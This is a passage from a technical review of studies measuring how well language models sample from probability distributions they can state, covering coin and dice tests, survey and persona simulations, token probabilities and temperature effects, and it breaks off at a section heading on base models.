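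The researchers made 100 independent calls for each problem, with reasoning turned off, and used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the answers with 10,000 draws from the true distribution. A model's score is the percentage of problems on which the test did not reject its answers. The best model, Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Super 120B, scored 32.6%. GPT-4o scored 23.9%, GPT-5.4 15.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 4.7%. A conventional random number generator scored 100%.

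These scores are low even though the test is lenient. It rejects a set of answers only when the p-value is below 0.0001. With 100 answers, the share at or below some value must differ from the true share by more than about 22 percentage points for the test to reject them. A model that always gave the more likely answer would fail a 70/30 target but pass a 90/10 one, so some of the passes may come from models that hardly vary their answers.

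These failures were hard to detect from single answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 97.8% of problems when Abaskohi and colleagues checked two answers per problem, but 33.8% when they checked 20.

GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-4o on this benchmark, although it did better on Jang and colleagues' targets. Jang and colleagues measured the average distance from the target on five short lists of options, while Abaskohi and colleagues counted passes on a much wider set of problems, many with continuous outcomes. Neither result alone shows whether newer models are better samplers.

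*UnpredictaBench* also can't measure the gap between stating and sampling, because it did not ask the models to state the distributions. When a problem describes only a program or a story, a model may sample badly because it misunderstood which distribution the problem implies. This is less likely when the prompt names the distribution, but the model may still not know how probable each outcome is.

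The newest models in these studies include GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Results differ between models and don't improve steadily from one release to the next, so they are a poor guide to how later models will perform.

### Whether a correct statement shows understanding

GPT-4o could have stated all five targets correctly by copying them from the prompt. Its JSON answers therefore show that it could find the figures and match them to the right options, but not that it understood that a 70% chance means picking an option in about 70% of many calls. The swap test adds little evidence of this, because a model can pick the option with the larger number without understanding probability.

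Xiao and colleagues used a test that a model can't pass by copying. They used Python to generate 100 flips of each of 11 coins, whose probability of producing a "1" ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They then paired every set of flips with every coin and asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether the flips came from that coin. The right answer was "yes" for the 11 matching pairs and "no" for the other 110.

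The model rejected the wrong coins with high accuracy and made minor errors on the matching ones. Some errors were understandable, since a fair coin can easily produce 48 ones in 100 flips and look slightly unfair. The matching pairs matter more to the result, because a model that answered "no" to everything would be right about 91% of the time overall but wrong on every matching pair.

Xiao and colleagues then had Llama produce its own flips, using 100 independent calls for each coin, and ran the same test on them. Accuracy on the matching pairs fell sharply for every coin except those with probabilities 0 and 1, which need no randomness. Llama often attributed its own flips to a coin with a higher probability of "1" than the one requested, because it had produced too many ones. The same model had judged the Python flips well, so the difference must come from the flips themselves.

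This is better evidence of knowledge than a restated figure, because the model had to compare a set of outcomes with a probability. But the task is easier than sampling in one respect, because the model could count all 100 flips in the prompt, whereas a model sampled in independent calls cannot see its other answers.

Arabi and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct could identify distributions from descriptions. One prompt described counting trials up to the first success, with a 0.551 chance of success on each trial. The model had to identify this as a geometric distribution with parameter 0.551. For five families of distributions, it gave the correct family and parameters for 90% to 100% of the targets. Its draws were far from those targets, with a median excess TV of 0.37 to 0.82 depending on the family.

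Naming the family requires some knowledge, since the word "geometric" does not appear in the description, but the model can copy the parameter from the prompt. A correct name also does not show that the model can work out the probability of each outcome. A student might recognize a geometric distribution but be unable to calculate the chance of needing exactly three trials, which is 0.449 × 0.449 × 0.551, or about 11%.

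Arabi and colleagues' other results suggest that this model often could not work out such probabilities. In a separate test on 100 targets from five further families, they asked the model to list possible outcomes with their probabilities. The lists they could read had a median TV of 0.71 from the targets. The model's draws had a median excess TV of 0.59 on the same targets, and they conclude that the written probabilities were as wrong as the draws.

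GPT-4o's written distributions had an average TV of only 0.03, but its prompts either listed the probabilities or made them obvious, as with a fair coin. Many of the prompts for the Qwen model gave only a formula or a description. For one target, the highest number on three four-sided dice, the prompt gave the formula (x/4)³ − ((x − 1)/4)³ for the probability that the highest number is *x*. To state the distribution, the model had to calculate 1/64, 7/64, 19/64 and 37/64 for the numbers 1 to 4.

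The format also made the task harder. The prompt asked for five outcomes, which may be too few to cover a wider target, and most of the model's lists were unreadable on a single attempt. With one version of the prompt, for 46 of the 100 targets, the model wrote lists in which every probability was zero. The model is also very small by current standards, with 1.5 billion parameters, and Arabi and colleagues limit their conclusion about written lists to models of this size.

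Whether the Qwen model has a gap between stating and sampling depends on what "state" means in the title of their paper. The gap is large if stating a distribution means naming its family and parameters. If it means writing out the probability of each outcome, the model did both tasks badly on the 100 further targets, and poor arithmetic could explain much of the error in its draws.

The clearest evidence from this model therefore comes from prompts that require no calculation. For biased coins, the prompt gave the probability of each side, yet the median excess TV was 0.36. Arabi and colleagues also used prompts that described colored balls in an urn or answers to opinion questions, with stated probabilities for up to six options. Even at the best of four temperatures, the median excess TV was 0.25 on both tasks. On the 100 further targets, which were harder, four untrained models with 3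 to 8 billion parameters did slightly worse than the smaller model, with a median excess TV of 0.63 to 0.72 compared with 0.59.

Gu, De and colleagues give two kinds of evidence about whether the stronger models understand the target distribution. First, they describe the models' written reasoning as showing a good grasp of the target. This evidence is informal, because they present examples without scoring them. Second, they put a random number in the prompt. Given 0.639 and seven colors, Qwen3-32B divided the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts, found that 0.639 fell in the fifth, and answered "purple", the fifth color.

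Qwen3 models with at least 8 billion parameters could use such numbers to produce draws that passed statistical tests for both equally likely digits and the bell curve. Copying doesn't easily explain this, since the model has to apply the target distribution to a new number each time. The result suggests that these models can work out what a correct draw requires and lack only a source of randomness that they can use in the right proportions.

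### GPT-4 and the 80/20 target

One earlier experiment found that models could follow stated percentages fairly well. *Simple distribution approximation*, a post on the forum LessWrong by participants in a 2024 research training program, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at temperature 1. The prompt told the model that the user would query it 100 times independently and that a given percentage of the answers should be "(A)" and the rest "(B)". It ended with "For this query, I choose (", so the model only had to supply the letter.

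The participants varied the percentage and counted the answers, then read the token probabilities for greater precision. Both models roughly followed the target across the range, GPT-4 more closely than GPT-3.5. The post gives graphs but no average TV, so a numerical comparison with GPT-4o isn't possible. The graphs do show that neither model always answered "A" when the target was 80/20.

The graphs also showed a faint S-shape, flatter near the ends and steeper in the middle. A perfect sampler would produce a straight diagonal line, answering "A" 20% of the time for a target of 20%, for example. The most extreme S-shape is a step, where the model always answers "B" when the target for "A" is below 50% and always answers "A" when it is above. GPT-4o's answers in the swap test fit a step, although two targets are too few to establish the whole curve. On the 70/30 target, GPT-5.4 and Llama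 3.3 70B fall between the diagonal and the step.

The difference may be due to the model. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were trained differently, and none of these studies gave both the same prompt. If post-training pushes probabilities toward a single answer, it may have done so more strongly in GPT-4o.

The wording of the prompt may also matter. The LessWrong participants noticed substantial variation between prompts, and Xiao and colleagues measured a similar effect with coin flips. They tested probabilities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, with 100 calls for each. When the prompt gave only the probability of a "1", Llama-3.1-70B had an average TV of 0.25, about the same as the score of a program that always gives the more likely answer. When the prompt gave both probabilities, the average fell to 0.12 with the better of two orderings. A perfect sampler would have scored about 0.03.

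The best wording differed between models. The wording that mentioned only the probability of a "1" was the best for DeepSeek-V3 and the worst for Llama. A prompt that works well with GPT-4 could therefore fail with GPT-4o even if the two models had similar underlying abilities.

Telling the model about the series of calls does not seem to be enough on its own. Jang and colleagues tried to correct GPT-4o with a prompt that described how it had answered over 200 previous runs and asked it to match the target, but it still had a TV of 0.30 on the 70/30 target. Another prompt, which named the bias and told the model to counteract it, reduced the TV to 0.125 on that target but increased it on three of the other four.

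A reader of the LessWrong post pointed out that "A" comes before "B" so often in ordinary text that a model may prefer it regardless of the target distribution. The reader suggested using two tokens with no obvious order, and a reply proposed "green" and "elephant". GPT-4o does prefer "A", since it always gave that answer when the prompt included no distribution. But it never answered "A" when the target favored "B", so this preference can't explain why it failed to mix the two.

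The GPT-4 result shows that a post-trained model can follow a stated distribution, but the experiment used only two options and one prompt format, so the result may not generalize. To separate the effect of the model from that of the wording, researchers would need to run the same prompts on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, over the full range of percentages and with more than one pair of answers.

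## Tests against the answers of human populations

When the target is a survey result, the prompt contains no figures to copy, so an accurate stated distribution shows that the model knows the result. If the model's simulated answers don't match the human distribution, the model may not know that distribution, or it may be unable to sample from it. To tell these apart, researchers compare both the stated distribution and the simulated answers with the same human data.

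### Three ways of answering the same survey question

Meister and colleagues used three sets of questions. They took 100 contentious questions from OpinionQA, a collection of Pew Research Center polls, along with the answers of Democrats, Republicans, men, women, Black Americans and white Americans. They added 100 international survey questions on which countries disagreed strongly. For the third set, they recruited 346 people to rate how likely they were to read books from a list of 235.

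The researchers got each model's answers in three ways: from the token probabilities of the options, from a list of 30 answers generated in one call, and from percentages the model stated as JSON. Some prompts only named the group. Others also gave the group's real results on five similar questions, which the researchers picked to differ from one another so that the model couldn't simply copy one. The table shows the TV distance from the human answers, averaged over all three sets and both kinds of prompt.

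| Model | Stated distribution | List of 30 answers | Token probabilities | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not available | 44% |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 21% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 35% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not available | 21% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 9% |

The last column is the knowledge-to-simulation gap, which for Claude 3 Opus is 0.325 ÷ 0.226 − 1, or about 44%. The gap is a ratio, so a model can have a small one just because it describes people badly. GPT-3.5 has the smallest gap in the table, but its stated distributions are the least accurate and its lists are worse than GPT-4's. The gap also depends on the questions: on the international surveys alone, it was 25% for Opus and 29% for GPT-4, the reverse of their order in the table.

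The lists are so short that even a perfect sampler would have had a chance error of 0.115, which inflates these figures. If this error is independent of a model's other errors, the total squared error is roughly the sum of their squares. Removing the chance error on that assumption would leave a gap of about a third for Opus and a tenth for GPT-4. This correction may be too large, because a model that plans its list, as GPT-4o seems to do, only has to round each share to the nearest thirtieth, which adds very little error. The true gap for GPT-4 on this measure is probably between 10% and 21%.

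The token probabilities were much further from the human answers. Meister and colleagues had them for three models, and all three did worse than an even guess, which gives every option the same probability and scored 0.363. The models put almost all their probability on one or two options, which produces a large error when people are divided. For example, Pew asked whether a person must believe in God to be moral, and 54.8% of respondents called belief important. A model that always answers "important" has a TV of 0.45, while an even guess has a TV of 0.05. On the international questions, where people in the same country often agree, the even guess scored 0.486 and none of the three models did worse.

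Choosing a better temperature reduced the error of GPT-4's token probabilities from 0.550 to 0.273, about the same as the error of its lists. But Meister and colleagues chose the temperature that best fit the human answers, which would not be available when simulating an unknown population. Even with this advantage, the token probabilities were less accurate than the stated distribution.

None of the models estimated the human answers very accurately. When Meister and colleagues asked crowd workers to estimate how groups had answered the American polls and the book questions, the workers' estimates had an average TV of 0.250. GPT-4's stated distributions were closer, at 0.204 on the same questions. The researchers don't consider the workers' score a high standard, because people are known to misjudge the views of the opposing party.

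Some of the models' errors came from missing knowledge. When prompted to answer as Democrats, the five models put the share "very unlikely" to read a book at 13% on average, while the real share was 33%. The gap shrank considerably when the prompt included real ratings of similar books. Better sampling would not have corrected the error, because the models' estimate of the distribution was wrong.

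### One description against a hundred personas

Social scientists who simulate surveys with a language model usually describe an imaginary respondent, called a persona, ask for that person's answer, and repeat this with many personas. Jang and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4o with 100 Pew questions, each with five ordered answers. They wrote 100 personas, each with a race, sex, age, education, income and party, in the same proportions as Pew's respondents. GPT-4o answered each question once as each persona, and the researchers pooled the 100 answers to each question. In a separate call with no persona, they asked GPT-4o to state how the whole population had answered.

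The pooled answers had an average total variation distance (TV) of 0.46 from the Pew results, compared with 0.22 for the single stated distribution. Chance explains little of the difference, since 100 perfect draws from five options would have a TV of at most about 0.08. The stated distribution's error was also large for a model that restated the simple targets in its prompts almost perfectly. GPT-4o evidently had only partial knowledge of American opinion, and the pooled persona answers failed to reflect much of that knowledge.

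To see how much each persona's answer varied, Jang and colleagues put 20 of the questions to five personas each and repeated every combination 50 times. In 57 of the 100 combinations, GPT-4o gave the same answer all 50 times. In 80, one answer made up more than 90% of the responses.

Each Pew poll has its own respondents, so the personas may not have matched the people who answered each question. Jang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with personas copied from each question's respondents. This did not reduce the total variation distance (TV), which was 0.484, slightly higher than before, though the difference was not statistically significant.

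Describing was more accurate than the personas even on the 25 questions where GPT-4o's stated distributions were least accurate, with a TV of 0.339 compared with 0.494. Selecting the questions this way puts describing at a disadvantage, so the result is evidence against the possibility that describing wins only on questions the model knows well. Across all 100 questions, the errors of the two methods were almost uncorrelated (0.008). If missing knowledge were the main cause of both errors, they should tend to occur on the same questions.

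The result also holds for three smaller open models. On the same questions, TV fell from 0.436 with personas to 0.293 with a stated distribution for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.525 to 0.241 for Qwen2.5 7B, and from 0.465 to 0.240 for Qwen3 8B. Some of the stated distributions were unusable, so those figures cover 96 questions for Llama and 82 for Qwen2.5. Stating the distribution also worked better for all three models on another 24 Pew questions with two to four possible answers.

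These comparisons all use the human answers as the standard, so they mix errors of knowledge with errors of sampling. For two of the open models, Jang and colleagues also measured the distance between the model's simulated answers and its own stated distribution, which leaves out the human data. The average TV was 0.507 for Qwen3 8B and 0.556 for Qwen2.5 7B (on 64 questions). The answers from Qwen3's personas were further from the model's stated distribution than from the population's actual answers. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that ignorance of the population can't explain all of the error.

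### Other surveys

In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) compared stated distributions with repeated answers on 92 questions from three surveys: the Wellcome Global Monitor on science and health, OpinionQA, and the World Values Survey. They tested 15 models and gave their main results for five, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large. A model stated the percentages, answered the same prompt five times at temperature 0.7, or answered five paraphrases of the prompt once each.

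Their score is based on the Wasserstein distance, which suits ordered answers better than TV does. The distance between distributions *p* and *q* on a scale of whole numbers is

W = Σ |P(k) − Q(k)|,

where P(k) and Q(k) are the shares of answers at or below point *k*. If everyone answers 1 and the model always answers 2, the distance is 1. If the model always answers 5, the distance is 4, although the TV is 1 in both cases. Kambhatla and colleagues divide W by its largest possible value, subtract the result from 1 and express it as a percentage, so 100 is a perfect match.

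With no demographic details in the prompt, the stated distributions scored 80.1 on average, compared with 64.0 for repeated answers and 64.1 for paraphrases. With only five draws, however, even a perfect sampler would average about 83 if people divided evenly among four answers. The models scored well below that, so the small number of draws accounts for only part of the 16-point difference. The temperature of 0.7 also made the repeated answers less varied than the models' own probabilities would have.

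The smallest of the five main models, OLMo 2 7B, was a partial exception. On OpinionQA it scored 72.3 when answering repeatedly and 65.4 when stating the distribution, and answering repeatedly also scored higher on the Wellcome survey. On the World Values Survey, stating the distribution was better by about 12 points. A small model may have trouble producing sensible percentages for some questions, which would remove the advantage of stating the distribution.

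Kambhatla and colleagues also trained a simple regression to correct the models' distributions, using human answers to other questions. After this correction, the three methods scored almost the same, between 84.6 and 85.1. On the World Values Survey, nine of the 15 combinations of model and method had exactly the same score, 80.3, probably because the regression produced much the same distribution no matter what the model had answered. The corrected scores are therefore weak evidence that the repeated answers contained as much information as the stated percentages.

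In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) compared models with the populations of 66 countries. They used only stated distributions because these had been the most accurate in Meister and colleagues' benchmark. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.86 out of 1. The score measures how well GPT-5 can report public opinion, not how well it would simulate individual respondents.

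### Economic games and personality questionnaires

*BehaviorBench*, by Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), tests the most recent models in this kind of comparison. Its human data come from online economic games and a 50-item personality questionnaire. In nine tasks, the researchers collected many individual answers from each model and compared their distribution with the human one. They also asked 17 of the 20 models to state the population's distribution.

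The table gives the Wasserstein distance (lower is better) for three of the tasks, with the simulated result first and the stated result second. In the first task, the model reads the rules of a game and makes an opening move on a scale from 0 to 100. In the second, it is given a person's demographic details and answers a personality item for them on a scale from 1 to 5. In the third, it predicts a person's one missing answer from their other 49 answers.

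| Model | Opening move | Item from demographics | Item from 49 other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 / 8.9 | 0.73 / 0.36 | 0.34 / 0.39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9 / 6.5 | 0.88 / 0.39 | 0.40 / 0.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 / 5.4 | 0.75 / 0.41 | 0.36 / 0.44 |
| Centaur-70B | 16.9 / 32.3 | 0.43 / 0.78 | 0.49 / 0.87 |

In the first two tasks, all 13 general-purpose models with both results described people more accurately than they simulated them. The opening moves come closest to repeated draws from a fixed prompt, and some models seem to have hardly varied their opening moves. In the dictator game, where a player decides how to split a sum of money with someone else, all nine Claude, GPT and Gemini models were exactly the same distance from the human moves, 25.8. The most likely explanation is that they all chose the same split every time.

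The order reversed when the models could see a person's other 49 answers, with 12 of the 13 general-purpose models simulating the population better than they described it, usually by a small margin. Every prompt described a different real person in detail, so the variety in the answers could come from the prompts rather than from the model. The comparison is also less equal, since the simulation drew on thousands of real answers while the description came from a single question about the population. With so few human answers per item, even resampling the human data gives a distance of 0.26, so most of the results in this column are fairly close to the best possible.

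Models that are good at describing people also tend to be good at simulating them. Across the 17 models, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.51. A model that encodes more information about a population has an advantage with either method, even if it uses less of that information when it simulates.

Centaur-70B, which its developers trained on the individual choices of participants in psychology experiments, reverses this pattern. Its simulated distributions were more accurate than its described ones on all nine tasks. It ranked second of 20 models at simulating populations and last of 17 at describing them. Huang and colleagues conclude that models trained on human behavior tend to reverse the usual order, but their figures support this strongly only for Centaur. Of the other three behavior-trained models with results for both simulation and description, two simulated better than they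 described on five of the nine tasks, and the third did so on three.

Centaur's poor descriptions may be a side effect of its training. It answered 38% of questions from an economics contest correctly, while the general-purpose Llama 3.3 70B answered 66%, so it may have become worse at answering any question about a population. Even so, Centaur's results show that a model can produce varied, humanlike answers without being able to state their distribution, and the reverse is also possible.

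Huang and colleagues also compared the standard deviation of the simulated answers with that of the human answers, for seven models near the top of their rankings. The six general-purpose models reproduced 53% to 70% of the human spread, and Centaur reproduced 93%. Claude Opus 5 came closest to the human average but had the narrowest spread of the seven. This lack of variety is consistent with models repeatedly giving their most likely answer.

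### Whether the models had already seen the results

Pew publishes its results as percentages, and the international surveys are public too, so a model may have read the figures that a researcher asks it to state. This hardly affects whether the gap exists. Memorized knowledge of a poll's result is still knowledge, and a model that can recite the result but not sample from it still has a gap.

The form in which survey results appear in training text may partly explain why models state the distribution of answers more accurately than they sample from it. News reports contain many sentences of the form "54% of Americans say", but few texts record the answers of one respondent after another. Training on such text therefore gives a model many examples of survey results stated as percentages and few examples of single answers occurring at the right rate.

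The book ratings are less likely to have this problem, because Meister and colleagues collected them in 2024, after OpenAI had released the version of GPT-4 they tested. On the books and the American polls together, GPT-4's lists had a TV of 0.237 and its stated distributions had a TV of 0.204, a gap of about 16%. The gap on the international surveys was larger, at 29%, but the 16% figure combines new data with old, so it doesn't settle the question.

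The accuracy of stated distributions also depends on what the model saw in training. In Liu and colleagues' study of 66 countries, the distributions stated by DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90 for the United States and 0.79 for Egypt and Myanmar. The researchers suggest that the lower scores result from a scarcity of text from some countries, though the model did surprisingly well on Mongolia and Slovakia. Researchers are most likely to want a simulation when no survey exists, but as Jang and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can then check the stated distribution in advance.

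### Whether one persona should vary

Jang and colleagues treat it as a failure that GPT-4o usually gives the same answer for the same persona. One could object that a model playing a real person should give the same answer each time, since a woman who opposes a law on Monday will probably still oppose it on Tuesday.

Whether the objection holds depends on what a persona represents. A persona that represents one particular person should give a stable answer, while one that represents everyone who fits the description should give answers that vary as much as theirs do. Six demographic attributes fit many people with different opinions, so the second reading suits these personas better. A fixed answer would be justified only if the prompt contained enough about the person to determine it.

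There is some evidence that such a description determines little about a person's answers. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) used 68 questions about work, answered by 263 Lithuanian employees. A statistical model was fitted to 163 of them to predict answers from eleven facts, including age, education, position and sector. For the other 100 people, its forecast error was only 1.0% lower than that of a forecast based on how often each answer occurred. The answers from a faithful simulation of someone with a given profile would therefore have to vary almost as much as those of the whole sample. This may not carry over to political questions, where party membership alone can be informative, and a larger sample might have revealed more.

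A stable answer becomes more reasonable when the model has enough detail about the person it is simulating. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė cite work by Park and colleagues, who simulated 1,052 Americans and compared how well the simulations matched those people's answers with how consistently the people repeated their own answers. Simulations based on interviews came close to the people's own consistency, while those based only on demographic facts did worse.

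The objection therefore weakens the finding that 57% of combinations never varied, but it doesn't explain the error in the pooled answers. If each persona represented one real person and gave that person's answer, 100 personas would match the population's answers to within sampling error. In the test with personas copied from actual respondents, the TV would then have been at most about 0.08, instead of 0.484.

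What the pooled error can't show is whether the answers varied too little or were wrong on average. The population's distribution is a weighted average of the distributions within its groups:

P(x) = Σ w_g P(x | g),

where w_g is the share of the population in group *g*. Suppose that half the population are Democrats, of whom 60% agree with a statement, and half are Republicans, of whom 40% agree. Overall, the population is evenly divided. A model that always answers "agree" as a Democrat and "disagree" as a Republican also produces an even division, so its pooled TV is 0, although it is off by 0.40 within each party. If 70% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans agree, a model that always gives each party's majority answer will say "agree" every time, and its pooled TV will be 0.375. The same lack of variation can thus produce a large error or none, depending on the question.

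GPT-4o's personas differed by party on many questions, but often in the wrong direction. On 25 questions with enough respondents from both parties, the difference between Democratic and Republican personas matched the direction in the Pew data 64% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Some of the pooled error must therefore come from misrepresenting the groups' views, and that part would remain even if every persona's answers varied properly.

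Prompts that request the answers of a whole group, as Meister and colleagues' did, avoid the objection, since a group of Democrats obviously holds different opinions. A version of the objection applies to the opening moves in Huang and colleagues' games. Those prompts gave the rules and requested a move, and if a model interprets this as a request to play well, there is no reason for its move to vary each time.

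Variation within a persona can also make a simulated person's answers inconsistent across questions. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested 14 models that return a probability for each point on a rating scale instead of text. Drawing answers from these probabilities matched the human distribution on each question much better than rounding to the average answer did. But the researchers drew each answer separately, so a simulated employee could be devoted to the job on one question and indifferent to it on the next. As a result, every model matched the correlations between people's answers less well than with rounding, and for seven models the match fell by more than half. Realistic respondents have to differ from other people with the same profile while staying consistent across questions, which separate draws can't achieve.

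## Measurements of the model's probabilities before and after post-training

Counting a model's answers can show that they miss the target distribution, but not whether the error comes from the network's probabilities or the decoder's sampling. Some interfaces return the token probabilities, which the network computes before the decoder samples, and these show that the error is in the network. Comparing base models with their post-trained versions gives some evidence of how the probabilities became wrong.

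### The error before any draw

Arabi and colleagues calculated the outcome distribution of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct exactly for 27 targets with at most 12 possible outcomes. The median TV was 0.37. The calculation involves no draws, so none of this error comes from chance.

Making a model more random does not always help, because its answers can already vary too much. In an extreme case, the model gave heads a probability of 0.678 for a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, which is a TV of 0.673. Always answering "tails" would have given a TV of only 0.005. The same model also varied too much on some targets with many outcomes. For the binomial and Poisson targets that stayed hardest after retraining, the standard deviation of its draws was typically 7 to 15 times too large.

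GPT-4o's probabilities err in the other direction. Jang and colleagues measured the log-odds between its two most probable answers, meaning the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. A 70/30 target requires log-odds of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. When the prompt gave no distribution, the log-odds were 6.50, making "A" about 665 times as probable as "B". With the 70/30 target in the prompt, they rose to 14.75, or about 2.5 million to one.

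The instruction thus moved the probabilities further from the target it described. The effect was larger for five options at 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%. The top two options were tied without the instruction, but the log-odds between them exceeded 16 with it. Jang and colleagues report readings with and without the instruction only for these two targets. These readings, together with the swap test, in which GPT-4o always gave whichever letter had the larger percentage, suggest that the model treats the percentages in the prompt as indicating one correct answer.

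The readings agree with the answers GPT-4o gave. For three options at 50%, 30% and 20%, the log-odds between the top two were 3.75, so the first should appear about 42 times as often as the second. In 200 calls, GPT-4o chose the first 98% of the time and the second about 2%.

### What temperature can correct

In the formula that turns raw scores *z* into probabilities at temperature *T*, the denominator is the same for every token, so it cancels when one probability is divided by another:

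ln(P(A) / P(B)) = (z_A − z_B) / T.

Temperature therefore divides the log-odds. Reducing GPT-4o's log-odds from 14.75 to the 0.847 that a 70/30 target requires would take a *T* of about 17. OpenAI's interface allows a maximum of 2, which would reduce the log-odds to about 7.4 and produce a "B" roughly once in 1,600 calls.

The same calculation for the other targets gives very different temperatures. The table compares the top two options only.

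| Target | GPT-4o's log-odds | Log-odds required | Temperature needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/30/20 | 3.75 | 0.51 | About 7 |
| 70/30 | 14.75 | 0.85 | About 17 |
| 40/30/15/10/5 | Over 16 | 0.29 | At least 56 |
| "1" and "5" at 50% each | 9.21 | 0 | None is high enough |

No single setting would work for all four, and a user would have to know the model's error in advance to choose the right one for each.

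A temperature of 17 would also ruin the output unless the decoder excluded every token except "A" and "B". Suppose the vocabulary contains 100,000 other tokens, each with a score 30 below that of "A". At temperature 1, their combined probability is about one in 100 million. At the temperature that gives "A" and "B" a 70/30 ratio, each other token is about 18% as probable as "A", and the model would output "A" or "B" about once in 12,500 calls.

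Gu, De and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem when they raised the temperature up to 10. At high temperatures, the models' answers were somewhat closer to the target but still failed the statistical tests. The models also failed more often to put a readable number in the required place as the temperature rose.

The equation also shows why no temperature could make Qwen favor tails. The log-odds of heads against tails are 0.74, and the target log-odds are −5.29, so *T* would have to be about −0.14. Temperatures are never negative, and raising the temperature without limit would only bring the probability of heads down to 50%, which is about a hundred times the target.

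Arabi and colleagues tested how much adjusting the temperature could reduce this model's error across 100 targets. When they used the correct distribution to choose the best temperature for each target, the median excess TV fell from 0.589 to 0.478, or by 19%. The best single temperature for all the targets, 2.76, reduced it by 13%. Setting the probability of invalid answers to zero and rescaling the rest didn't help at all, so the error lay mainly in how the model divided probability among the valid outcomes.

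Adjusting the temperature helps more when the model ranks the options correctly but gives the top one too much probability. That may be why a well-chosen temperature halved the error of GPT-4's token probabilities in Meister and colleagues' survey tests.

### Probabilities that a text only implies

*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick et al., 2024) reported similar errors before the recent work on stated percentages, using texts that imply a probability without stating it. One text describes a bag with 98 blue and 99 red marbles, from which someone takes one without looking. The probability of red is 99/197, or 50.2%, but GPT-4o assigned "red" a probability of 99.7%.

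They tested 12 post-trained models on 165,000 marble problems and on short stories, such as one about lightning striking a tree in a grove of two species. For each option, they added up the probabilities of its common spellings, with and without a capital letter or a leading space. A rule that always gave the more numerous option 70% was more accurate than every model on both sets. On the marble problems, the average TV, converted from their distance measure, was about 0.11 for that rule, 0.28 for GPT-4o and 0.33 for always choosing the more numerous color.

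Irrelevant details of the prompt sometimes had more effect than the numbers. When the prompt listed purple marbles before white ones, GPT-4o mini favored purple in all 100 combinations of numbers that the researchers tried. When white came first, the model tended to favor whichever color had more marbles. An average over many prompts can hide such effects, because a preference for the first option in one prompt may offset a preference for the second in another.

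The marble problems give counts, so a model must at least compare two numbers. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) removed that requirement by using ten familiar situations, such as flipping a coin, rolling a die and picking a card. They tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat on prompts with and without words such as "fair" or "uniformly at random". Only the prompts with these words clearly set a target distribution, since a request to pick a Shakespeare play doesn't require every play to be equally likely.

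GPT-4.1 gave "heads" a probability of 0.999 when told that the coin was fair. For a fair die, it gave its answer, "4", a probability of 0.924, where 0.167 would be correct. Both models described the right distributions for such situations in informal chats. Toney-Wails and Wails present these chats as unscored examples, but a model is unlikely to misunderstand which distribution a fair coin should have.

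Asking for randomness sometimes made the answers less random. When the prompt asked DeepSeek-Chat to pick a card uniformly at random, the probability of its answer rose from about 0.6 to 0.994, and it answered "7 of Hearts" every time. GPT-4.1's answers mostly became more random. The probability of its chosen Shakespeare play fell from 0.66 to 0.20, and that of its chosen date fell from 0.36 to 0.028. The correct probability for a date is 0.0027, so 0.028 is about ten times too high, though Toney-Wails and Wails call it nearly perfect because the difference is only about 0.02.

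The averages come from only five answers per prompt, and the interfaces return only the 20 most probable tokens at each step. These data are enough to establish a probability of 0.999 for heads, but they are a weaker basis for comparing the two models on bingo balls or playing cards, where an answer takes several tokens and the interfaces don't show most of the alternatives.

### Readings taken after reasoning or inside a list

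All of these readings concern answers that the model gives immediately. If a model reasons in writing first, a reading at the moment of the answer reflects only that one piece of reasoning, as with the model that first writes an arbitrary digit. The outcome distribution is an average over all the reasoning the model might produce:

π(x) = Σ P(r) P(x | r),

where *r* is a piece of reasoning, P(r) is the probability that the model writes it, and P(x | r) is the probability that it then gives answer *x*. A reading taken after one piece of reasoning gives a single P(x | r), which can be near 1 on every run even when the outcome distribution is 70/30.

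Gu, De and colleagues therefore rely on repeated answers in their main tests. To measure token probabilities, they switched reasoning off and had the models output a digit directly. This avoids the problem but doesn't measure the models in the mode people normally use. The difference can be large. Without reasoning, Qwen3 models answered only "42" when asked for a number from 1 to 100.

Earlier entries in a list have the same effect as earlier reasoning. In *D-Models and E-Models*, Gu, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for long lists of numbers with given frequencies and recorded the token probabilities at each entry. In one task, "4" was to appear 20% of the time and each of the other eight digits 10%. DeepSeek-V3's probabilities at a single entry had an average TV of about 0.82 from this target, because it put nearly all the probability on one digit. Averaged over the whole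 list, its probabilities had a TV of only about 0.07, so these nearly fixed choices added up to almost the right proportions.

Four of the eight models followed this pattern, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The others, including GPT-4o and Mistral Small, spread their probability more widely at each entry. GPT-4o's average TV at a single entry of the same task was about 0.48, which is inaccurate but well short of total collapse. This seems to conflict with Jang and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o wrote its 20-entry lists in nearly the same order every time. The length of the lists may explain the difference, since a model can plan 20 entries more easily than hundreds. In either case, probabilities measured in the middle of a list are a poor guide to the probabilities for a fresh draw.

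### Base models and their post-trained versions

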